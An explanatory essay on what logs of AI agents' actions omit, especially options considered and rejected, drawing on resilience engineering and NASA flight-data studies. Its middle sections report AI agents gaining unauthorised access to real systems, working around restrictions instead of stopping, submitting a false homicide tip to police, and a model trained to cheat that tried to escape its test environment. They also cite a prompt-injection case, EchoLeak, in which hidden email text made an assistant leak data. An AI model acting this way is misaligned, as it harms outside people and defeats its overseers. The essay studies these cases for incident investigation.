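# Options not taken: what records of AI agents' actions leave out, and what can be inferred without it

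## What does a record of an AI agent's actions contain, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Organisations use agents to write and review code and, increasingly, to run parts of their everyday business. An agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps with nobody watching, so the people responsible for it depend on a trace, which is a stored, time-ordered record of one run's inputs, tool calls, results and outputs.

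A record of an AI agent's actions shows what the agent did. It usually omits the options the agent considered and rejected, and it cannot include those the agent never noticed. These omissions matter when explaining how an agent succeeded, because saying that it adapted well, or gave up one goal for another, means comparing what it did with something else it could have done.

### How a run becomes a trace

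A language model only produces text. An ordinary program turns it into an agent by running a loop. The program sends the model its instructions, the task and a list of tools. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back for the model's next response. The loop normally ends when the model returns an answer instead of a tool call.

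*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) identifies four kinds of information in each step of an agent's run: the agent's internal reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it carried out, and what the environment returned. An agent fixing a reported software fault often needs more than 40 steps, and a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Huo and colleagues also stress that a model's output depends partly on chance, so the same task may produce different tool calls on a second attempt. A run therefore contains many decision points, where more than one next action was possible, and for each of them the record contains the one action that followed.

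An alternative that an agent considered and rejected is most likely to appear in its reasoning, which logs capture less reliably than other information. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs, timings and context, but fewer keep reasoning or the permissions that governed an action. They explain that a logging program can observe a tool call as it happens, but can store reasoning only if someone exposes it. Some tools try to recover missing reasoning afterwards. Watson, for example, reconstructs candidate reasoning from the agent's visible inputs and outputs, so its results are inferred rather than recorded.

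### What logging conventions store

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common conventions for monitoring data, so that one company's tools can read records from another company's software. Its conventions for generative AI are the closest thing to a standard for agent traces. The basic unit is the span, which records one operation with a start, an end and a set of named fields, and can contain other spans. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* gives an example from the coding assistant in the VS Code editor, where a question produces one span for the whole agent run (`invoke_agent`), containing a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call.

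Such a tree records order and duration but little about purpose. Krishnachaitanyakc (2026), in *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation*, gave the example of a 1,200-millisecond run consisting of a model call (400), a web search (350), a summary (200) and another model call (250). An operator cannot tell from these four spans whether the first model call drew up a plan or attempted an answer. The proposal was to add a `plan` operation to label planning, but no new fields. A `plan` span would therefore show that planning took place and how long it lasted, but would have no dedicated field for the plans that the agent discarded. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the conventions included the operation by August 2026 but still had the status "Development" and no official release, so field names may change.

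OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing instructions, user messages or model outputs unless the user opts in, because this content is often large and sensitive, and storing it can raise costs and conflict with privacy rules. The arguments and result of a tool call are also opt-in. Without them, the record of the call is limited to details such as the tool's name and type, an identifier, the timing and the class of any error. A default trace could show that an agent called a restart tool without showing which service it restarted.

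Suppose that a team switches everything on. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of standard fields, has fifty entries, from the model's name to the documents it retrieved. None of them is for an action that the agent considered and did not take, and none is for the probability that the model gave to some other continuation. A few fields come close:

- The field for output messages can hold several candidate responses to the same request. It does so only if the developer asked the model for several, and the candidates are alternative drafts, which the model need not have compared with each other.
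- The field for tool definitions lists the tools that the agent had. That resembles a menu of possible actions, but OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends leaving it empty by default because it can be large. It is also a menu of tools and not of actions: a single shell tool accepts any command, and a tool on the list may refuse the call.
- The message format has a part for reasoning text received from the model, as OpenTelemetry's published code for it shows, and another field counts reasoning tokens. The count shows only how much the model wrote. The text may mention a rejected option, if the model happened to write it down and the provider passed the text on.

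Commercial formats can record more detail about each step but still leave out rejected options. AWS's *Track agent's step-by-step reasoning process using trace* documents the format for agents on Bedrock, Amazon's service for building them. A step there can include the prompt, the model's raw output, a "rationale", the input to whatever the agent invoked, and the observation that came back. If a step fails, a further record gives the reason. The format has no field for rejected options, so one could appear only in free text such as the rationale, which is a single string. Some developers add a field for rejected options to their own logs, but neither format includes one.

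### An example: restart or roll back

In this invented example, an agent looks after an online shop's computer systems at night. When the checkout service starts to fail, the agent investigates and restarts it. The agent could apparently have rolled back the last release instead, restoring the previous version of the software. The trace below includes the arguments and results of tool calls, which a default trace leaves out, but not the model's written reasoning.

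| Time | Operation | Content (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:05 | Model call | Input: alert, 38% of checkout requests failing. Output: call `get_status` for checkout |
| 02:14:09 | Tool call | Version 4.12, released 01:32; memory 97% full |
| 02:14:12 | Model call | Output: call `read_log` for checkout |
| 02:14:15 | Tool call | Repeated "out of memory" errors, the first at 01:50 |
| 02:14:20 | Model call | Output: call `restart_service` for checkout |
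| 02:14:31 | Tool call | Restart completed |
| 02:15:36 | Model call | Output: call `get_status` for checkout |
| 02:15:40 | Tool call | Version 4.12; memory 41% full; 0.2% of requests failing |
| 02:15:44 | Model call | Output: report that checkout works again after a restart |

The next morning, an engineer reads the trace. The errors began 18 minutes after a release, so the release may have caused them, and the engineer wants to know why the agent did not roll it back. The trace shows what information reached the model before the restart, but that does not establish the reason for the restart. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace evidence through agent runs, distinguishes what influences a decision from what supports it, and points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without supporting it. The full memory may well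 have prompted the restart. Whether it was a good reason to restart rather than roll back depends partly on what else the agent could have done.

Two terms make the engineer's question more exact. The feasible set, *F*, is all the actions that were possible at a decision point. The consideration set, *C*, is the part of *F* that the decision-maker took into account. At 02:14:20 the restart was in *F* and, on any ordinary reading, also in *C*. The rollback could have been in *C*, in *F* but not in *C*, or outside *F*.

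The agent may have **considered and rejected** the rollback, in which case the rollback was in *C*. For example, it may have preferred the restart because it estimated that a rollback would take ten minutes and would also remove an urgent correction to the shop's prices.

**Possible but unnoticed.** The rollback was in *F* but not in *C*, which makes it an unnoticed option. The agent had a working rollback tool, and the status report gave the release time, but the model went straight from "out of memory" to a restart, and the rollback played no part in the choice.

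**Believed possible by the analyst, but unavailable.** The rollback was not in *F*. Version 4.12 may have changed the database format so that the previous version could no longer read it, or the agent's account may not have had permission to change releases. The engineer has then compared the restart with an action that nobody could have taken, or at least that this agent could not have taken that night. The log survey by Wang and colleagues found that permissions are among the things logs record less consistently, so the engineer may have no easy way to discover the mistake.

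All three cases could produce this trace, with the same status report, the same errors, and the same call to `restart_service`. But they call for different repairs. An agent that rejected the rollback may have the wrong priorities or the right ones, an agent that missed it may need better instructions, and an agent that had no means of rolling back may need only wider permissions.

Statisticians treat this as a problem of identification, which concerns whether any amount of the same kind of data could single out one answer. A thousand more traces ending in a restart would not help the engineer, because they would fit an agent that always rejects the rollback, one that never notices it and one that cannot perform it. A different kind of entry might help. If the agent had attempted a rollback and received a permission error, the trace would show that the rollback was blocked. If it had asked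 a tool how long a rollback would take, the engineer could reasonably infer that it was aware of the option. The restart trace has no such entry, and an agent need not leave one.

### Terms from resilience engineering

Resilience engineering studies how systems keep working under expected and unexpected conditions by adjusting what they do. A system here includes people, equipment and procedures together. The field developed around human work in settings such as aviation and medicine, but its vocabulary applies fairly directly to AI agents.

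Safety-II is the view that safety is the ability to succeed under varying conditions. Investigators who hold this view study successful everyday work as well as failure. To them, the restart deserves attention even though the shop was selling again within two minutes.

Work-as-done is how people or agents carry out work in practice, which may differ from how procedures describe it or managers imagine it. If the shop's written procedure calls for a rollback whenever failures follow a release, the trace is good evidence that work-as-done departed from the procedure, but it does not explain why.

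An adaptation is a change in how an agent or a team works, in response to changed conditions or in anticipation of them. Identifying a change requires a baseline. Calling the restart an adaptation to the full memory implies that the agent would have acted differently if the memory had been half empty. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different.

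A trade-off is a choice that gives up some of one goal to gain more of another, compared with an available alternative. The restart brought checkout back quickly but left a suspect release in place, while a rollback would have taken longer and might have removed the cause. The agent gave up a possible lasting repair for speed only if a rollback was available. If the new database format had already ruled that out, the engineer would be wrong to infer a trade-off from the restart.

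## Why does resilience analysis need the options not taken, and where does it get them?

Whether the night-time restart was a trade-off depended on whether a rollback was available. Most of the main concepts of resilience engineering similarly describe an act by its relation to other acts that were possible at the time. Even the field's account of accidents does this. The chapter *Resilience Engineering* in the textbook *Behind Human Error* (2010) treats accidents as breakdowns in the adaptations needed in a complex world, rather than as malfunctions of a system that normally works. An investigator who takes this view may have to look for an adaptation that nobody made, which no record of actions contains.

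### Four concepts and the alternatives they require

Erik Hollnagel, one of the founders of the field, argued in *The ETTO Principle* (2009) that people and organisations constantly divide limited time and effort between preparing an activity and carrying it out. Thoroughness means making sure, before acting, that the conditions are right and that the action will have no unwanted effects. Efficiency means reaching the goal with as little time and effort as possible. Hollnagel called the balance between them the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off and collected the informal rules people use to strike it. For example, they skip a check because the result is normally fine or a colleague will look at it later.

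In the restart example, the agent looked up the service's status, read its log and called for a restart, all within 15 seconds of receiving the alert. To say that the agent traded thoroughness for efficiency, the engineer must know of a more thorough option it had, such as comparing memory use before and after the release, and roughly how long that would have taken. If the status report and the log were the only sources of information, the agent skipped nothing. The engineer does not need to show that the agent considered the longer option, because according to Hollnagel people often make this trade-off by habit.

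A sacrifice decision is harder to establish. David Woods, another founder of the field, described it in "Essential Characteristics of Resilience" (2006) as giving up a production goal for a time, or relaxing the pressure to meet it, to stay clear of danger. A surgeon does this by switching from a keyhole operation to an open one, and a flight crew does it by breaking off an approach because of possible wind shear. The option not taken is to carry on, so the analyst must know that the crew could have continued the approach, that continuing would have served a goal they still had, and that they turned away because of the danger. Turning away because the airport has closed is not a sacrifice, since the crew could not have landed there. The outcome is little help, because nobody finds out how the abandoned approach would have ended, and a well-judged sacrifice can look afterwards like an unnecessary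 delay.

Jens Rasmussen's model of work in "Risk Management in a Dynamic Society" (1997) requires a map of possibilities, not just one alternative. It treats everyday work as movement within a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which accidents may happen. Management's pressure for efficiency pushes work away from economic failure, and people's tendency to save effort pushes it away from unacceptable workload. Together they tend to move work towards the limit of acceptable performance, and people may not know where that limit is until they cross it.

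An agent that restarts a service instead of looking for the cause of a problem may be well inside the limit on a quiet night and close to it during the busiest sale of the year, but the trace would contain the same `restart_service` call in both cases. To judge how close the call was to the limit, the analyst has to know how much further the agent could have gone before something broke, and runs that ended well do not show that. To claim that the agent has been drifting towards the limit, the analyst also needs a series of runs in order to compare what the agent does now with what it did earlier.

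Woods and Matthieu Branlat, in "Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail" (2011), used "margin of manoeuvre" for the possible actions and spare resources that let a system keep coping when demands are greater than expected. This margin consists entirely of options not taken. Two agents could leave identical traces even if one had a standby server in reserve and the other had nothing left to try. Telling them apart would require an inventory of what each could still have done.

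### The warning against "could have"

Explanations built on such alternatives face a long-standing objection, and much of its experimental basis comes from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's "Hindsight ≠ Foresight" (1975). Participants read about an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of several outcomes had been. Fischhoff told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred. Whether or not this was true, they gave that outcome a higher probability than participants who were told no outcome, and they judged different details in the text to be relevant. In further experiments, people who knew an outcome tried to answer as if they did not, or to guess how others without the knowledge had answered. They overestimated how much they or the others would have foreseen.

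Hindsight changes which details seem relevant, and this effect may matter most to someone reading a trace. An engineer who has since learned that release 4.12 was faulty will probably see the release time as the most important item in the status report, though at 02:14 it was one item alongside a memory reading of 97%.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, turned this into a rule for investigators in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006). He starts from local rationality, the principle that people do what makes sense to them at the time, given their goals, their knowledge and where their attention is. Statements that a crew could have or should have done something else describe events that did not happen. They may be true, but they don't explain what the crew did, and an investigator who stops there has only measured the crew against a course that became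 obvious later. Hollnagel gave a related warning about the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, which is that organisations expect people to be efficient, then blame them for not having been thorough when thoroughness turns out to have been the better choice.

Resilience engineers use comparative concepts, though some of their best-known writers distrust comparisons. The two positions are compatible if investigators distinguish the options the actor saw from those an analyst supplies afterwards.

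Options that the actor saw belong to the consideration set, *C*, while an analyst's options may belong only to the feasible set, *F*, or to neither. Dekker's objection applies to treating an option in *F* as though it had been in *C*. The engineer can test "The agent could have rolled back the release", a claim about *F*, by checking permissions and database formats. Those checks can't support "The agent preferred a restart to a rollback", because that claim is about *C*. An option outside *C* may still be part of an explanation if the investigator asks why the actor didn't see it. The reason might be, for example, that a status page shows the release time in small print.

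The concepts also differ in which sets they require. Margin of manoeuvre depends only on *F*, as does the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off if it includes habits. A sacrifice decision also requires *C*, because someone who never saw the danger, or never thought of carrying on, did not decide to give anything up.

### Does the distinction hold for an AI agent?

Four incidents in cybersecurity tests are a hard case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. An analyst who knows about the mistake sees a choice between breaking into a real organisation's system and leaving it alone, whereas under the instructions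 the models received, the choice was between attacking a practice target and failing the exercise.

Woods (2025) had described this kind of mismatch several months earlier in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, a set of slides from December. The slides cite the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts correctly for the world its model describes, but it is actually in a different world and cannot tell the difference. On that account, an investigator should start with the agent's model of its situation and ask how it came to differ from the real situation.

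But the models could have changed their view during the runs, because they came across evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, gives a preliminary diagnosis of two failures. The first is motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted the evidence in a way that let them keep believing in the simulation. The second is recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. At that date, Anthropic had not settled how far the models had worked out that their access was real, or whether they knowingly disregarded the signs. The list of intrusions could not show what the models were aware of, and the company was turning to other evidence, including runs repeated with deliberate changes to the environment.

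If the developer stored an AI agent's complete inputs, an investigator trying to recover the agent's view of events can read everything that reached the model during the run, in order. Nobody can do that for a pilot, who has looked out of the window, half heard a radio message and remembered a similar flight. But the inputs show only what the model could have learned from the run. Dekker distinguishes information that was physically available to people from information they actually noticed, and the same distinction applies to a model with 100,000 tokens of input.

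The assumption of local rationality applies less well to agents. It is a reasonable starting point for people, since few pilots or nurses set out to do their work badly, and it leads an investigator to look for the conditions under which an odd act made sense. With an agent, there may be no such conditions. The act may have been partly due to chance, or a disposition the agent acquired in training may explain it better than anything in the run. In the work it described in August, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to succeed at its tasks. The company's publicly available models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

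An investigator of AI agents can therefore keep the distinction as a rule about evidence by recording whether each alternative came from the agent or the analyst. It is less safe to assume that the agent had a coherent view of its options that an investigator could recover.

### Where "stopping" comes from

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published more cases from its own tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and getting around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's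 general explanation that most of the behaviours are forms of "persistence", in which Claude, unable to complete a task as given, "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

The explanation compares what the models did with an act they did not perform. That alternative could have come from the trace, the models' reasoning or a norm.

A trace does support the claim that stopping was possible. At almost every step, the model could have answered that it was unable to finish, and the run would normally have ended there. An exception is a test program that replies to every early answer with an instruction to keep going. The analyst can be more confident that stopping belongs in *F* than that the rollback does, because establishing it requires only knowledge of the agent's design, not an investigation of the shop's database.

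Evidence that the models had thought of stopping would have to be sought in their reasoning. A model might have written that it could report the failure to the user, then given a reason for carrying on. Anthropic's general explanation does not depend on any such passage, because it would be equally true whether a model considered stopping and rejected it or never thought of it.

The remaining possible source is a norm, and the wording of the categories suggests one, since it describes a form that Claude submitted "when it should not have". A norm is also needed to single out stopping from the other things an agent could do when it meets a restriction. If the data lies behind a fee, the agent could ask the user to pay, look for a free source, or hand over a partial result and say what is missing. The trade-off depends on which alternative the workaround is compared with. A workaround disregards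 somebody's access rules, and it gains a finished task compared with stopping but perhaps only a few minutes compared with asking the user. "Instead of stopping" expresses a judgement, a sound one in most of these cases, about what a well-behaved agent does when it meets a restriction.

Sometimes the trace includes the norm because someone wrote it into the instructions. In August, Anthropic told outside organisations that test its models to state what is in and out of scope, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. When they ask a model to try to escape from a test environment, they are also supposed to tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. If a model carries on after such an instruction, we know it was told about the alternative, but not whether it weighed it.

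The police tip case shows what can happen when written instructions don't cover an action. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a form for sending information to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit form submissions. Anthropic said the model "appears" to have been producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone, and that its view of the cases might change with further analysis.

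Filling in the form was hardly persistence, since it was a direct way of doing the task. The alternative, leaving the form alone, comes from a norm that the instructions did not contain. Applying that norm may partly be hindsight, because the person who wrote the list of prohibitions had not foreseen the case. But the norm against giving police false information about a murder is much older than the test, and the page in front of the model showed what the form was for. For any alternative that comes from a norm, an investigator can ask whether the norm existed beforehand and whether the actor could have applied it with the information it had. Here the answer to both questions is yes, which justifies criticism of the act but does not explain why the model sent the tip.

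The model left the name and contact fields empty, and readers can easily infer a reason from this without noticing. The empty fields are consistent with an agent that was obeying the rule against entering personal data, and so adapting the task to a constraint. They are equally consistent with an agent that had no name to give, or one that filled in only the required fields.

The October report also does not show how often Claude models stop. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts the company reviewed or the share of runs that contained such behaviour. The review was a search for actions that Anthropic had not intended, so a run in which the model met a restriction and gave up would not have counted. "Most" therefore refers to most of the behaviours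 found, and does not mean that Claude works around most of the restrictions it meets.

Searches on this scale probably cannot avoid the problem, because a program can search for the address that an action leaves, but restraint usually leaves nothing so distinctive. For its September assessment, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

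Where a report does give the number of runs, the runs without the behaviour can show what else the model could have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The other 34 runs are good evidence that the same model could take part in the evaluation without doing so. They do not show that it stopped at the point where the nine runs went wrong, because it may have found the data by a permitted route or failed before it reached that point. A closer comparison would need runs that start from the same decision point, which replay is meant to provide.

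How much of this matters depends on the repair. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has built tools that blocked all of the described cases in the company's tests. Such a block removes the workaround from the feasible set, and developers can install it without knowing what the model considered. They do need to know that when teaching a model to stop on its own, because a model that never thinks of stopping presumably needs different training from one that thinks of it and decides against it.

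### What investigators of AI agents ask to keep

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. One of its examples is a 2024 study by Mylius that used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports and arrange them in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the events that could have caused it. Because the method starts from a known outcome and a written report, the alternatives in the tree are ones the analyst proposed, whether the analyst is a person or a model.

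*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. It draws on human-factors methods, which trace an accident through a chain of causes from organisational practice down to individual error. A cognitive error can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action. The paper defines a decision-making error as a failure to properly consider, evaluate and select among possible courses of action, so an analyst cannot apply this category without a list of courses that the agent did not take.

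The definition covers both an agent that never considered a course and one that considered it and judged it badly. One example from Ezell and colleagues is a coding assistant that builds its own form for collecting card details instead of using safer ready-made components from the payments company Stripe. If the assistant had overlooked the components, the mistake would arguably belong in their observation category, which includes an assistant that overlooks existing code and plans a duplicate. The finished form would look the same either way. Ezell and colleagues treat cognitive errors as labels for forming hypotheses about visible flaws, and do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

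Ezell and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a real case, EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email make the office assistant reveal private information. They could not tell from the public record whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted user's request, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would want detailed activity logs, the model's reasoning, and documentation of the defences and the later repair.

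In their general recommendations, Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep much more than a default trace contains. The table relates the main items to questions about options, which is not how the paper arranges them.

| Record to keep | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| The actions that each tool allows, and what access it requires | Whether an alternative was in the feasible set |
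| The tool's state before, during and after use, and any errors | Whether the alternative would have worked at that moment |
| Complete inputs to the model and to the software around it | Whether the agent had the information it needed to notice the alternative |
| The model's reasoning | Whether the model wrote about the alternative |
| Model version, settings and random seeds, with access to the system | Whether an investigator can reconstruct the run |

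With the first two of these records, the engineer in the restart example could have found out within minutes whether a rollback was possible. The records provide less information about the consideration set. Only the model's reasoning bears on it directly, and Ezell and colleagues note that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. They do not ask agents to record rejected options separately.

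Retention periods also limit what evidence is available. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation requires, and cite Anthropic's practice of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. The model sent its tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, more than ten weeks later. Anthropic still had the transcript of its own test. If this had been a customer's agent with logs on a 30-day schedule, the evidence might have been deleted before anyone knew there was something to investigate.

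Resilience engineers have written little about the traces of AI agents. Woods expects agents to misbehave, and expects the consequences to grow as people delegate more authority to them. The remedies in the December 2025 slides concern coordination between people and machines: diagrams of what software agents will do next, tests of how well agents work together after a disruption, and ways of preserving a system's capacity to manoeuvre before it runs out of responses. The slides do not discuss how to read an agent's log.

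The closest thing in them to a method for studying past events is a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues (2025), who traced step by step how automated systems had helped or hindered the crew. They found that automation can counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to recover, which removes options from the crew's feasible set. They also found that the cues available to a crew can be too ambiguous for it to diagnose the fault, which may keep a workable option out of its consideration set. Their analysis concerns the pilots' options, and investigators of AI agents have little earlier work to follow when they study the automated system's options instead. Aviation does offer a precedent for working from machine-made records, in a NASA study that looked for pilots' adaptations in flight data.

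## Can adaptations be detected in action data alone?

An airliner's flight data recorder stores speed, altitude, control positions and hundreds of other values, and many airlines have analysts who search the recordings for events they consider unsafe. Like an agent's trace, these recordings leave out what the crew considered doing. In the NASA study *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) looked for pilots' adaptations in these recordings. They took the Safety-II view and wanted to know what pilots do on the many flights where nothing goes wrong.

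### What the interviews contributed

Before analysing any recordings, the team interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at a US airport and 12 airport tower controllers with an average of 33 years' experience. It asked the pilots about specific unexpected events they had dealt with in routine work, because it wanted to learn how the work was actually done.

The team identified 17 strategies in the answers and grouped them under four abilities that Hollnagel considers essential to resilience: anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. Pilots said, for example, that they predict when fuel or time will run short, listen to other crews on a shared radio frequency for signs that a plan will not work, delay decisions until they know more, and change the order or pace of tasks to suit their workload.

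Many of these strategies would be hard to find in a flight recording because listening to the radio or deciding to wait doesn't move any controls. The team chose two strategies that seemed likely to affect the recorded data, anticipating a shortage of resources and managing priorities, and worked out how each might appear in the data. The analysts therefore knew from the interviews what to look for. Without the interviews, they would have had to guess which of about 300 recorded variables might reveal a strategy, so the study was not a pure test of what can be learned from action data alone.

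### A learned score in place of the missing flight

To study anticipation, the team used high-speed exceedances, in which an aircraft coming in to land is still too fast at 1,000 feet. A pilot who sees this coming can act early to prevent it. But the claim that a pilot prevented an exceedance is counterfactual, because it means that the same flight would have been too fast without the pilot's action, and no recording shows what would have happened without it.

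The team used a statistical model as a substitute, and trained and tested it on 500 flights with an exceedance and 500 without. Janakiraman (2017), in *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning*, had designed the model for a common difficulty: an airline knows which flights had an exceedance, but nobody has marked the moments at which the trouble developed. At each point in the approach, the model calculates a score between 0 and 1 from everything recorded so far. The highest score becomes its prediction for the whole flight:

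ŷ = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the scores at the *n* points of the approach. Training pushes ŷ towards 1 for flights with an exceedance and towards 0 for the others. It has to lower every score for an uneventful flight, since the highest can be low only if all of them are, whereas a flight with an exceedance needs just one high score. The model learns which moments distinguish the two groups, although its only labels are for whole flights. In Janakiraman's test on flights not used in training, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.98, meaning that the model would score a randomly chosen flight with an exceedance higher than a randomly chosen flight without one 98% of the time.

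Holbrook and colleagues then examined flights that had no exceedance but whose score had risen above 0.5 and later fallen. They took the fall as a sign that the pilot might have acted to prevent an exceedance. On one flight, the selected speed was unusually high for that stage of the approach. When the crew lowered it, the nose rose slightly, the aircraft slowed and the score dropped sharply. On another, the aircraft was descending unusually fast and gaining speed until the pilot reduced the rate of descent. Its speed then held steady, still higher than on 90% of uneventful flights but not high enough to count as an exceedance. These two flights are illustrations, and the study does not estimate how often pilots prevent exceedances.

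The reasoning is that a high score means a flight resembles others that ended in an exceedance, so if it ends safely, something must have changed its course. This uses other flights to estimate how the same flight would have ended without that change, which is reasonable only under certain assumptions.

One assumption concerns what the other pilots did. They too corrected problems as they noticed them, so the score reflects how such flights end when crews make their usual corrections. The claim about prevention concerns something else, namely how the flight would have ended with no correction:

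- The score approximates P(exceedance | flight so far).
- The claim requires P(exceedance | flight so far, no correction).

If pilots correct a particular excess of speed 99 times out of 100, nearly all flights with that excess will end safely. The model will then learn to give the excess a low score, so the correction will not appear as a fall in the score. The method may therefore miss the adaptations that pilots make most reliably.

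Uneventful flights can also involve adaptation. *The contribution of pilots to resilience in normal operations*, by Billman, Hobbs and colleagues, reports a survey of 90 pilots in which about 21% of flights were not "textbook", meaning that the pilot had to think beyond standard procedures. Many such flights presumably fall within the range of values that the NASA team treated as normal.

A score of 0.5 also doesn't mean a 50% risk in ordinary service, because half of the flights in the sample had an exceedance, a much higher share than normal. If one approach in 100 normally ends in an exceedance, a state that is equally common in flights with and without one carries a risk of about 1% in service. A high score can therefore show that the risk had increased without showing that an exceedance was likely.

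Finally, the model learns correlations, and one of the strongest involved the flaps, the wing surfaces that help slow the aircraft. One nautical mile before the 1,000-foot checkpoint, crews had set the final flaps on about 85% of uneventful flights but only 12% of those with an exceedance. Janakiraman suggested that on one flight the high speed might have delayed the flaps, and did not conclude that late flaps cause exceedances.

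Janakiraman also looked at two uneventful flights that the model had wrongly classified as exceedances. On one, a speed setting had been too high and returned to normal after the crew engaged the autopilot, so the alarm indicated a real correction. On the other, the flaps were late but the speed was normal throughout, and the model was simply wrong. A later fall in the score helps to separate such cases, but a change in the wind could also lower the score, and a pilot who slows down may only be following an instruction from air traffic control.

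### Where pilots check their controls

To study the strategy of managing priorities, Holbrook and colleagues did not need to model what would otherwise have happened. Before take-off, pilots must check the rudder, ailerons and elevators by moving them through their full range, but they can decide when and where to do it. These movements are distinctive, so the team could locate the check in recordings of 980 departures from Barcelona.

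In 478 of them (48.8%), the pilots made the check at one intersection, where aircraft turn onto the taxiway parallel to the runway. The five most common places, all at 90-degree turns, accounted for 67.7%. No crew made the check before starting to taxi.

Where pilots do their checks is informative because they choose the place. An analyst knows from the procedure that they could do the checks along most of the route to the runway. If the place did not matter to them, the checks should be scattered along the route, so the concentration at the intersection suggests that something there influenced them. Holbrook and colleagues suggested that pilots there can see the runway and the queue, and so estimate when they will take off, and that they have less to think about because only one plausible route remains.

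Other explanations would fit the same map. An airline might teach its pilots to make the check after that turn, or new pilots might copy their captains. The airport's layout might also make aircraft often slow down or wait at the intersection, in which case many checks would happen there even if pilots chose the moment at random. An analyst could test this last explanation by comparing the share of checks at each place with the share of taxiing time spent there.

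Comparing quiet and busy hours would test strategy more directly. Pilots should move the check when the queue is long if they are adapting to manage their priorities, but not if they are following a habit.

Holbrook and colleagues concluded that the recordings contained evidence of strategies, but that operators' own accounts were needed to understand why they acted as they did. They recommended interviewing pilots who fly from Barcelona. Comparing flights with a written procedure also leaves the reasons for deviations unknown. They cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% fully complied with the height and route of the published arrival procedure. Some of the other crews may have been avoiding storms, but the count cannot show how many.

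### Pairing recordings with pilots' accounts

NASA later collected both kinds of evidence about the same flights. *Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study* (Fettrow, Stephens and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from 24 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 737 simulator in crews of two. Their approaches to Charlotte, North Carolina, included problems such as thunderstorms, unexpected tailwinds and an autopilot that failed to turn. The researchers recorded flight data, video, eye movements, and heart and brain activity.

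The next day, each crew watched a video of its thunderstorm flight. A researcher paused it after every minute and asked both pilots what they had been doing and thinking. The video served as a prompt because people describing routine success may forget details or think them unimportant (Holbrook, Stephens and colleagues, 2023, *Learning About Routine Successful Pilot Techniques Using a Cued Retrospective Think-Aloud Task*).

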